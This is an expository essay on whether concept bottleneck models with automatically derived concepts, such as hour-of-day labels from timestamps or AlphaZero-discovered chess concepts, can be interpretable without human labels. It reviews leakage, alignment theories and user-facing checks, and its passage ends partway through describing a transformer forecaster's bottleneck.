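# Whether automatically derived concepts make a model interpretable without human labels

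## Concept bottleneck models and what human labels do in them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first computes a short list of values, called concepts, each meant to stand for something a person can understand. It then makes its prediction from those values alone. A classifier of bird photographs might have concepts for wing colour and beak shape, and a model that grades knee x-rays might have one for bone spurs. A user can read the concept values behind a prediction, change one of them and see how the output changes. The early models learned their concepts from labels that people had attached to the training examples, which takes a lot of work. Many newer models instead get the values from a timestamp, a simple statistical model, a clustering step or another neural network.

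*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a bird classifier with a unit for a wing colour, such as black. People recorded the wing colours they saw in photographs, and training pushed the unit towards those records. Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2026), in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series*, trained one component of a network that forecasts quantities such as hourly electricity consumption to be "similar, but not identical" to the hour of day. They took the hour from timestamps in the data, so nobody had to annotate anything. Yet "hour of day" is hardly less clear a concept than "black wings", and a clock is much more reliable than a person judging colour. If the wing-colour unit gets its meaning from human labels, the hour-of-day component must get its meaning from something else, and it is not obvious that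 the same source could give meaning to a concept produced by a clustering algorithm.

### The encoder, the predictor and the bottleneck assumption

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The encoder g maps an input x, such as the pixels of an image, to k concept values, and the predictor f maps those values to the output. The encoder is usually a large network and the predictor a small one, often a single linear layer whose weights a person can read as a list. So only the predictor is open to inspection. The encoder, which computes concepts such as "black wings" from the pixels, is as opaque as any other deep network.

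*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, states the assumption behind the design as a conditional independence, y ⊥ x | c, meaning that given the concepts c, the input x adds nothing about the output y. This is different from the claim that the predictor receives only the computed concept values, which is true by construction in a plain CBM. The independence assumption also requires the chosen concepts to contain everything in the input that bears on the answer, which the architecture cannot guarantee. If the list of concepts leaves something out, either the predictions get worse or training encodes the missing information in the concept values, alongside what they were supposed to hold.

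### The supervised original

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets. The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) supplied 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one visit. The task was to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of arthritis severity, which the researchers condensed to a scale of 0 to 3. The concepts were ten clinical findings, such as narrowing of the joint space on one side of the knee. The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The model had to identify the species by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes.

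They trained the two halves in three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels and the predictor learns to go from the true concept labels to the output; the two halves meet only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the predictor to whatever values the encoder actually produces. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

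task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the concept loss measures how far the computed concepts are from their labels. A large λ holds the concepts close to the labels, and a small one lets the task bend them. At λ = 0 the labels play no part and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle.

| Training | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
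|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

RMSE is root mean square error, so lower is better throughout. The ordinary network was trained without concept labels. Its concept figures come from linear probes, which are simple regressions that Koh and colleagues fitted afterwards to predict the concepts from its layer activations.

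On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance and may have improved it slightly. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. On the bird task, accuracy fell slightly with joint training and by about six and a half points with the other two methods. The results probably differ because radiologists use the same ten findings to assign the knee grade, so those concepts nearly define the target. The 112 attributes of plumage and beak may not separate 200 species as well.

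The more distinctive result came from simulating an expert's corrections to the concepts. In these interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the model's concept values with the true ones at test time, as a radiologist might on spotting that a supposed bone spur was an artefact. On the knee data, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best, which makes sense because its predictor had learned from true values. On the bird data, they replaced related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and the gain was large only after they had replaced several groups. They call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

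Two side experiments in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) show that a concept can have a clinical name, or match its labels well, without being a reliable way to correct the model's predictions. In one, a jointly trained knee model had λ, the weight on the concept labels, set to only 0.01. Feeding in the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. Its units still had clinical names, but the labels had influenced them too little for the names to be useful. In the other, replacing the small non-linear predictor with a linear one left concept and task accuracy about the same but made interventions less helpful, and Koh et al. could not explain why.

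### Four jobs in one label

In the bird classifier, a single annotation, "black wings: yes", serves several purposes at once, so they are easy to mistake for one.

First, someone has to choose the concepts. For the knee x-rays, clinicians had done this long before the model existed, and Koh and colleagues think CBMs are most promising in fields like this, where practitioners already define the task through a standard set of concepts. They also used statistics to narrow the lists. They dropped eight of the eighteen available knee findings because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, and they cut the bird attributes from 312 to 112 by keeping only those present in at least ten species.

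The label also fixes what the concept means by using a word people already share. "Rufous" has a meaning among birders independent of any neural network. The label then ties the word to examples, and the encoder learns from those. The probes give some idea of how much this matters. The ordinary network was trained on the same x-rays for the same task, but the clinical findings were harder to recover from it (an average correlation with the labels of 0.72, against 0.84 in the bottleneck models). Learning the task alone had not produced the radiologists' concepts, at least in a form that a linear probe could find.

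The label also sets a standard for error. Without a label, it is meaningless to say that a unit is wrong about the wings, and equally meaningless to intervene, because there is no true value to put in. People tend to overlook this role when they discuss the cost of annotation, though it is the hardest one to replace.

The human labels did these jobs somewhat less well than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each bird annotation, and some wrote "red belly" where others wrote "rufous" for the same species. Koh and colleagues smoothed out these differences by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. A photograph can therefore have a label that no annotator gave it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that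 some images consequently have labels for body parts that are out of view. In the knee data, a single radiologist read each finding except joint space narrowing. Most findings were not assessed in participants who showed no sign of arthritis at any visit, and Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and filled in the missing values with zeros.

The models still had uses, but even concepts from human labels, the supposedly clean case, depend a fair amount on formula. In some respects they differ from automatically derived concepts only in degree, so it is useful to ask which of the four jobs of human labels a given method does by other means and which it leaves undone.

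### Semantics, grounding and four meanings of "without labels"

Knab and colleagues divide the work similarly but more coarsely, into concept semantics and concept grounding. Semantics covers which concepts a model uses and what each one means. Grounding connects each concept to patterns in the input, so that the model can detect it in new data. A method can be strong on one and weak on the other. For example, a list of well-chosen English phrases has semantics but no grounding, while an undescribed feature that fires reliably on some recurring texture has grounding but no semantics.

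Concepts can be named before or after a model learns to detect them. In what the survey calls the top-down order, someone chooses the vocabulary first and the model then learns to detect each item. Koh and colleagues worked this way, as do methods that ask a language model to propose the vocabulary. In the bottom-up order, an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the data, and a person or another model names them later. A top-down vocabulary may leave out concepts the task needs, while bottom-up methods may find patterns that people have no words for.

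With this in hand, the phrase "without human labels" turns out to cover at least four situations.

In the mildest, labels exist and were simply free. A timestamp records the hour of every measurement, so each training example comes with an exact value for "hour of day". Formulas can do the same. The survey mentions a time-series model from 2022 that computes predefined statistics and learns to combine them into concepts. Another method, which van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) describe in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, an earlier preprint on the forecaster, takes its concepts from a temporal logic whose formulas translate into plain sentences, for instance that a temperature must not stay above some limit for longer than a set time. All four jobs get done in these cases. A researcher chooses the concept, a public convention or a definition fixes its meaning, and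 the clock or the formula supplies both the examples and the standard for error. It is fitting, then, that the survey's main table files the 2024 version of the timestamp model under ground-truth labels for semantics and for grounding alike, exactly where it files Koh and colleagues. By that classification the forecaster is a supervised CBM whose annotator happens to be a clock. (The filing fits its other concept less comfortably. That one is the output of a simple linear forecaster fitted to the same data, and a forecast is not a ground truth about anything except what the linear forecaster predicts.)

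The labels can also come from another model. In a popular method from 2023, the language model GPT-3 lists phrases that should help with the task, and a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, scores how well each phrase fits each image. The phrases use ordinary words, so they look as meaningful as the labels in the bird dataset. But the only standard for whether a phrase fits an image is now the vision-language model's score, and nobody has measured how often that model is wrong on this task. Knab and colleagues remark that the method may simply replace one limiting assumption, access to annotated concepts, with another, access to a foundation model that already gets those concepts right. How serious that is depends on the domain. A general-purpose model has probably seen many black wings, but one would want to check its scores for sclerosis of the medial tibia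 before trusting them.

In other cases, an algorithm discovers patterns first and somebody names them afterwards. The name is then a hypothesis about what the detector responds to. Testing it requires examples on which to judge whether the name applies, and so requires a small amount of the labelling that the method was meant to avoid. These methods also often return hundreds or thousands of features, more than anyone will inspect.

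Finally, some models have concepts that never receive a name. Self-explaining neural networks, a design from 2018, learn a small set of "basis concepts" that are trained to be varied and smooth but need not match anything in a person's vocabulary. The timestamp forecaster has something comparable in its free component, a part of the bottleneck that its makers trained towards no concept. Koh and colleagues trained a self-explaining network with ten concepts on the knee x-rays, then probed its concept layer for the ten clinical findings. The probes' error was 0.676, against 0.680 for the ordinary network and about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. So the radiologists' concepts were no more accessible in a layer designed to be interpretable than in an ordinary network. The test covered only one dataset and two training runs. The ten learned concepts could in principle have stood for other things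 worth knowing, but without names it is difficult to say what.

### What human labels leave open

Concept bottleneck models can have problems even with a full set of careful annotations. The best known is leakage, which occurs when a learned concept carries more information about the output, or about another concept, than the true concept does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) makes this definition precise using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

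High concept accuracy does not rule this out. The bird classifier's unit for black wings produces a graded number, while the label is only yes or no, so two photographs labeled "yes" can get different numbers. Those differences may have nothing to do with wings, but the predictor can still use them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about it, and minimal if it contains only that information. Concept accuracy is evidence of sufficiency but not of minimality. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that graded concept values leak information even without joint training, when the encoder has finished training before the task is introduced.

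Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, through concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Training can then encode clues about spread in the value for tumour grade, because this improves the recommendations. A clinician who reads the grade sees only part of what the recommendation is based on. If she corrects the grade, she also overwrites the hidden clues, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

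In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage is benign. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, he says, and a model with incomplete concepts and no leakage will be inaccurate. For example, without the concept "scales", such a model can no longer recognise a reptile. He holds that a leaky model can still respond properly to corrections if its training also minimises the task error with all the concepts set to their true values. To the complaint that users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concept scores, he answers that incomplete concepts cannot fully explain a prediction in any model, leaky or not. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read off why the model gave an answer, even if a model without leakage would have predicted less accurately. A leaky CBM may still serve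 someone who wants to correct it.

The other gap is between the people who wrote the labels and the people who will use the model. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, treat an intuitive concept as a property of a user's understanding of a domain, not of the data. In their example from health records, counting a code for insomnia towards the concept "anxiety" might improve predictions of psychiatric outcomes, but a clinician may say that this is not what she means by anxiety. A black-box encoder fitted to labelled patients could make that association without anyone noticing. In their method, the user starts each concept with one feature she considers typical, then accepts or rejects further features that the algorithm proposes, so she can read the finished definition as a list. The user still supplies the meaning of each concept,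 but without labelling any patients. They tested the method only with simulated users.

The same gap appeared when people had to use the bird labels. One experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* needed six concepts that participants could check for themselves while telling two species of sparrow apart. The experimenters excluded attributes such as predominant body colour as too open to interpretation, used only photographs that clearly showed the relevant parts of the bird, and reworded the remaining labels.

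## What makes a concept meaningful to a person

Participants in the sparrow experiment could check the reworded attributes because each one matched something they could already see and name. This kind of match is probably the most common standard for a meaningful concept, but there are others. Some researchers set conditions on the whole model, and others count any concept that people can learn to use. A concept defined by a formula also seems to have a meaning before anyone has trained a network on it. The differences between these standards are clearest for automatically derived concepts, which can easily meet one standard and completely fail another.

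### A match with the person's own vocabulary

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a concept is interpretable only to a particular person. A doctor may want an explanation to use the word "intraepithelial", which her patient would not understand. The paper's theory therefore includes the person as well as the machine.

Marconato and colleagues start from generative factors, the features of the world that determine what an input looks like, such as the colour and shape of an object in a picture. These factors may be correlated because they share background causes. A machine turns the input into a list of internal values, while a person turns it into her own concepts and gives those concepts names. Her concepts need not match the generative factors. A colour-blind person cannot tell apart some wavelengths that helped to make the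 image, and most people can see that an apple is red without knowing the biology that ripened it. Marconato and colleagues treat the person's concepts as understandable by definition, which leaves the question of how the machine's values must relate to them.

They define alignment first for a simple case, in which the factors can change independently of one another and the person understands some of them. Each machine value that ought to be interpretable must then have the form

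M = μ(G, N),

where G is a single factor that she understands, N is random noise and μ is some function. M must depend on no other factor: with G held fixed, forcing any of the rest to change must leave M as it was. M must also respect order. As G increases, the average value of M must either always increase or always decrease. A unit can therefore stretch, bend or reverse the person's scale, but it can't jumble it. The same definition applies when the person's own concepts take the place of the factors.

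Marconato and colleagues describe a process they call name transfer, which helps explain these requirements. It works like a game in which a person has a knob for each concept she can name and a display of the machine's units. She turns the colour knob, and if one unit moves steadily with it, she labels that unit "colour" and goes on to the next knob. Nobody has such knobs for real photographs, so researchers approximate them by feeding annotated inputs to the model and looking for units that match the annotations.

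Many researchers have hoped to get interpretability from a weaker property, disentanglement, which means roughly that each unit carries information about at most one factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the single-factor requirement alone, with no requirement about order. To see what that leaves out, consider pictures of objects that vary in colour, from blue (0) through purple (0.5) to red (1), and in shape, from square (0) to round (1). One unit simply equals the roundness. Another depends only on colour, in one of three ways:

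| Colour knob | Aligned unit | Shuffled unit | Folded unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blue) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (purple) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 (red) | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

All three versions are perfectly disentangled, because changing the shape never changes the colour unit's value. The aligned unit is reversed and slightly nonlinear, but a person who has seen that high values mean blue can guess the rest. The shuffled unit still contains all the information about colour, and a small network could recover it, but a person changing the colour from purple towards red could not predict whether the unit's value would rise or fall. The folded unit is worse, because it gives the same value for pure blue and pure red. A person would probably still notice that the shuffled and folded units relate to colour and label them "colour".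 That label would be correct but incomplete, and she would misread the units' values.

Marconato and colleagues then relax the simple case. A machine might record an object's position as an angle and a distance, while a person thinks in terms of left-right and up-down. They therefore allow a block of units to match a block of concepts, provided the person can follow the transformation inside the block. Which transformations people can follow is a question for psychology, and they suggest user studies. They also allow for concepts that affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person who knows this would not call a unit "temperature" if heating the metal changed that unit but not the colour unit.

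They say alignment is not enough, because a person can still misread an explanation made of aligned concepts if she is distracted or the explanation contains too much. Perfect alignment is also unnecessary. People communicate successfully using words they understand slightly differently, and only the concepts and values that occur in explanations have to match. For example, a model that classifies apples as ripe or unripe should match its user's concept of red, but not necessarily blue.

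Every measure of alignment that Marconato and colleagues discuss requires human concept labels for some set of inputs, even when the model's concepts were derived automatically. Ideally these labels come from the person who will use the model, since a crowd or a language model may give the same word a different meaning. Unsupervised training doesn't remove this need, because without some built-in bias it cannot guarantee even disentanglement. It may not take many labels, though. If the units are already aligned, changing each concept once is enough to find its unit, so the work grows in proportion to the number of concepts. If the units mix the concepts together, it can take up to 2 to the power of that number. A method that derives good concepts automatically could therefore avoid most of the annotation, but someone still has to label enough inputs to check that the concepts are good.

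### Conditions on the whole model

A model can have well-aligned concepts and base its answers on something else. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) requires an interpretable model to use its concepts. It begins by describing the person the model must be interpretable to, called a bounded formal user. She has a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word fits an object, and a limited capacity for working things out. If she rates an apple 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", she might multiply the two and rate it 0.27 for "small and round". A model is interpretable to her if it meets three premises. The paper restates each premise as a symmetry, meaning something that must stay the same when something else changes.

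*Concept alignment* requires each word to have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. Any change to an object that raises the user's score for a word must also raise the model's score. If she thinks an enlarged apple is bigger, the model's value for "size" has to go up. The amount of the increase doesn't matter, since people use different units too.

*Dependence of the prediction on the concepts* requires that any change that leaves every concept score the same also leaves the output the same. Turning an apple upside down doesn't change its roundness or size, so a model that identifies apples by those two concepts should give the same answer. Barbiero and colleagues measure this by considering small changes around an input and comparing the directions in which the output moves with those in which the concepts move. The result is 0 if every movement of the output corresponds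 to some movement of the concepts, and 1 if none does.

*Hypothesis space alignment* limits how the model may combine its concepts. A rule with a thousand conditions can be perfectly clear word by word and still defeat any reader. Barbiero and colleagues describe an acceptable class of functions by a transformation that leaves its members unchanged. A linear function, for example, always equals the average of its values a little to either side:

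f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)].

For f(c) = c², the right-hand side is c² + δ², so a user who can understand only straight lines must reject this function. The paper presents these premises as one possible set among many. Different users would need different premises, just as different postulates give different geometries.

The argument for such a theory is that it makes interpretability measurable, and the measurements catch failures that a reader would miss. In one experiment, Barbiero and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5 produce answers together with chains of thought, which are written reasoning. The words had ordinary meanings, but the score for dependence was consistently above 0.8, so the prediction had little to do with the text that appeared to justify it. They also tested concept alignment on the word "red", using copies of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger red. Three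 vision-language models mostly disagreed about which of two copies was redder, and two of them could change their answers when the copies swapped places. For the model that made the most errors, the researchers recovered the right order perfectly by matching each image to the nearest of a set of ordered examples inside the model's own image encoder. The encoder therefore contained information about redness that the model's answers did not reflect.

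Satisfying the dependence premise can make a model less accurate. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, and the one that predicted through 623 concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a side channel for information the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, because one can train the residual never to disturb the interpretable part, then switch it off to examine that part alone. This is useful, but the residual's contribution still reaches the output without passing through a concept the user shares.

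The conditions themselves also have a gap when the labels are yes or no. The constraint that Barbiero and colleagues derive for concept alignment compares only pairs of objects that the user ranks differently. If she marks two photographs "black wings: yes", they are not such a pair, so the constraint doesn't prevent leakage in their scores. The dependence test doesn't detect this leakage either, because it holds the model's own scores fixed, including any hidden information in them. A leaky bird classifier could therefore meet all the constraints. Graded human scores would narrow the gap, and the single-factor requirement of Marconato and colleagues rules out such leakage.

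The more serious objection is that Barbiero and colleagues assume what a user can understand instead of testing it. They examined Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 supervised concepts, and found that its next-word predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them at a time. They acknowledge that 500 is still too many for a person to inspect, and cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse. Yet a weighted sum of 500 concepts is linear, and linearity is their example of a test for what a user can understand. They could add a limit on the number of concepts, but they would need to observe people to set it. Their experiments measure how far models satisfy the constraints, not whether a person then understands the model.

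### Concepts a person could learn

Alignment, in either version, starts from words the user already has, which seems restrictive when the model is better at the task than she is. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the program, which learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, had formed representations that correspond to many human chess concepts. But this correspondence may weaken in the deeper layers of a strong player. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. If a person's present vocabulary sets the standard, most of what those deeper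 layers contain is meaningless to her, however well the network plays.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, propose a different standard. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They test a concept by teaching it to another agent and checking whether that agent then does better. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find beaks on birds she hasn't seen before.

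They looked for such concepts in AlphaZero without labelling any positions. The program chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. Schut and colleagues searched for a direction v in the network's internal space along which positions on the preferred line score at least as high as those on the rejected one:

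v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations on the two lines. Many directions satisfy this, and they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero. This is how they make the concept minimal.

Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts by teaching each one to a student, a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero. They trained the student on positions in which the concept determines the best plan, then tested it on other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. As a control, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because their directions were no easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which suggested that people might already know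 the ideas.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on a different set of three or four. They first solved puzzles to establish a baseline, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts for them or told them which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

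All four improved, with scores rising from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, this pattern of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3, though the gain would still be more than twice the error.

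"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" describes its study as a proof of concept, and it is hard to claim more with four people. It also raises the possibility that the solutions primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves, although such players search for unobvious ideas all the time. The experiment with machine students had a control, but no grandmaster studied a random selection of AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style.

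It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move in front of the black king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move created a small weakness that allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not clear what unites the examples or makes them a distinct concept.

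The strongest objection to teachability as a standard is that a person can pick up a skill from examples without being able to say what she has learned, and the puzzles tested only the skill. A defender could answer that much expert knowledge is like this, and that a grandmaster who finds the right move has understood something. That may be enough for somebody who wants to play better chess, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to write down why a model reached its decision.

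If no word exists for a machine's concept, people could coin one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts even where they seem to agree. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A familiar name like this can lead people to see what they hoped to find. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment_M, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

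They agree that it may always be possible to describe a new idea at length in existing words. But a person without the word "house", who had to describe the thing each time, would find conversation slow and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A useful word also has to be general enough to come up often and specific enough to tell people something. They doubt that larger models will come to share human concepts on their own, because machines that outperform people are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

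To show how this might work, they added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. They trained it on prompts containing the word, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. Two of the demonstrations taught the model concepts that people already understand, the length of a response and the variety among several responses. Only the third went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word, good_M, on the difference between those it rated highest and lowest. When they then asked for an "extremely good_M" response, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good_M".

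The gap of 0.6 is modest, partly because Gemma rates nearly everything a 4. But the demonstration shows that a person can refer to a machine concept and use it in a sentence without first matching it to a human concept. Hewitt and colleagues add that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. A person would still have to learn what good_M means from how the model responds, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves.

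### Meaning from a definition

"Hour of day" needs no teaching or labelled examples, because anyone can derive it from a timestamp using a rule that existed long before the network. The same is true of a moving average or the highest temperature in a week. On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its definition, so it doesn't matter how many people annotated it. The view is attractive for the forecaster that van Sprang and colleagues built, where values can also be checked against the clock.

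However, definitions alone cannot teach someone what words mean. Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only with other Chinese words. She could look up words for ever without learning what any of them refers to. Harnad argued that some symbols must be tied directly to the ability to recognise things through the senses, and that others can then be defined by description. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". "Hour of day" passes this test, because people can read clocks and know what mornings are like. A forecast calculated from past electricity readings probably passes too, for anyone who knows what the readings measure. But a formula over the activations of another neural network is defined by numbers that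 nobody recognises as anything.

Precision alone is also not enough, because every unit in every trained network has an exact formula, since its weights are known. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers have the complete program for the whole network's behaviour and don't regard that as understanding. A definition must therefore be short enough for a person to follow if it is to give her a meaning, so the user's limits in Barbiero and colleagues' account also apply here.

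The most damaging reply is that defining a concept settles what a unit is trained to predict, but not what the unit ends up representing. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment that shows this. It used computer-drawn images of a white shape on a black background. The shape and its size were settings in the drawing program, so the labels were correct by definition. The researchers trained an encoder on complete labels for shape and size, with the figure always in the centre of the image. They then froze the encoder, moved the figures towards the edges and trained a predictor to say whether each was closer to the top right or the bottom left, using only the shape and size units. The predictor did better than chance, although units that represented only shape and size should have been useless for this task.

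The definitions of shape and size were sound, but the encoder had never seen a figure off centre, so it had no reason to learn to ignore position. A component that van Sprang and colleagues trained to be similar to the hour of day could have the same problem. It might track the hour closely on the training data but also carry information about the weather, or track the hour less closely in a season missing from that data. Labelling the component "hour of day" gives the reader a meaning straight away, but someone still has to measure what the component responds to.

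### Three checks

An evaluator can apply these standards to a particular model by testing whether a particular user can say what the concept is, predict its value on new inputs, and predict how the model's output will change when that value changes.

A concept passes the first of these checks if it has a definition or a familiar name. The AlphaZero concept with the queen sacrifice fails, at least for now. This check takes the least effort, but it is also the easiest to pass by accident. For example, the shuffled and folded colour units would both pass if the user were content to call them "colour".

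A test that asks the user to predict values is harder to pass by accident. The tester shows her new inputs, asks her to predict the concept's value for each, and compares her predictions with what the unit computes. Comparing them with a label or a formula instead would test whether she understands the word, not the model. With the folded unit, she would expect red and blue to get opposite values and would see at once that they get the same one. The grandmasters' final round of puzzles was similar, but they had to find AlphaZero's move rather than say how strongly the concept was present.

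The remaining check is whether the user can predict how the model uses the concept. She says how she expects the output to change, and someone then changes the concept's value to see if she was right. A concept can pass the other two checks and fail this one. In Koh and colleagues' weakly supervised knee model, for example, a clinical name did not guarantee that a concept would pass. A user may also be right about the direction of the change but wrong about its kind. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good_M", a reasonable person would have expected a bad recipe. Gemma instead refused, on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. The responses it scored lowest were often refusals.

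## A forecasting model trained towards a clock and a linear forecast

The forecaster that van Sprang and colleagues built at the University of Amsterdam has two concepts: the hour of day and the output of a simple linear forecasting model. Both easily pass the first of these checks because a person can follow their definitions. It is less clear that they pass the other two, because training pushes parts of the network to resemble the concepts without requiring a match, and the measure of resemblance ignores some differences that would matter to a reader. The researchers described the model in an October 2024 preprint and expanded the work in a 2026 journal manuscript.

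### Forecasting with Autoformer

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the hourly electricity use of each of 321 customers. A forecaster takes a window of recent measurements and predicts the ones that follow. In most of the tests below, it predicts the next 96 steps, which is four days of hourly data or sixteen hours of data taken every ten minutes.

Van Sprang and colleagues adapted the network that Haixu Wu and colleagues introduced in *Autoformer* (2021). It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and passes a sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the sequence. Unlike a standard transformer, Autoformer repeatedly splits the series into a slow trend, found with a moving average, and a remainder that contains the daily and weekly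 cycles. Its attention also compares whole stretches of the series instead of single points. It shifts the series against itself, finds the delays at which the two copies match best, and combines the stretches that line up. In hourly traffic data, these delays clustered around 24 and 168 hours, or one day and one week.

The network takes two inputs, the measured values and their timestamps. Each timestamp is given as four numbers: the hour of day, day of week, day of month and day of year. The network also receives the timestamps of the steps it has to predict, since these are known in advance.

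Autoformer's first half, the encoder, processes the input window, and its second half, the decoder, produces the forecast. Concept bottleneck models use overlapping names for different parts. The bottleneck sits inside Autoformer's encoder, so the "predictor" in Koh and colleagues' sense is everything after the bottleneck, including the whole decoder.

### Building the bottleneck

Van Sprang and colleagues first fit a linear autoregressive (AR) model to the same training data. It predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of as many past values as the transformer's input window contains. For example, an AR model with weights of 0.7 on the latest reading and 0.3 on the one before would predict 17 after readings of 10 and then 20. The weights show how much each past reading counts.

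They then take an Autoformer with three encoder layers and make the second one the bottleneck. Each encoder layer has an attention block, made up of several "heads" that work in parallel, and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each time step separately. The bottleneck can go in either block. In the attention version, training pushes one head towards the AR model's output and a second towards the hour of day, while a third, the free component, has no target. In the feed-forward version, they split the block's output into three slices and assign them in the same way. They also train models without a free component.

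A residual connection normally adds each block's input to its output, so information can bypass the block unchanged. Van Sprang and colleagues removed this connection at the bottleneck because the network could otherwise route any information around the concepts. The free component may restore some of the lost information, but its location is known, so researchers can monitor what passes through it.

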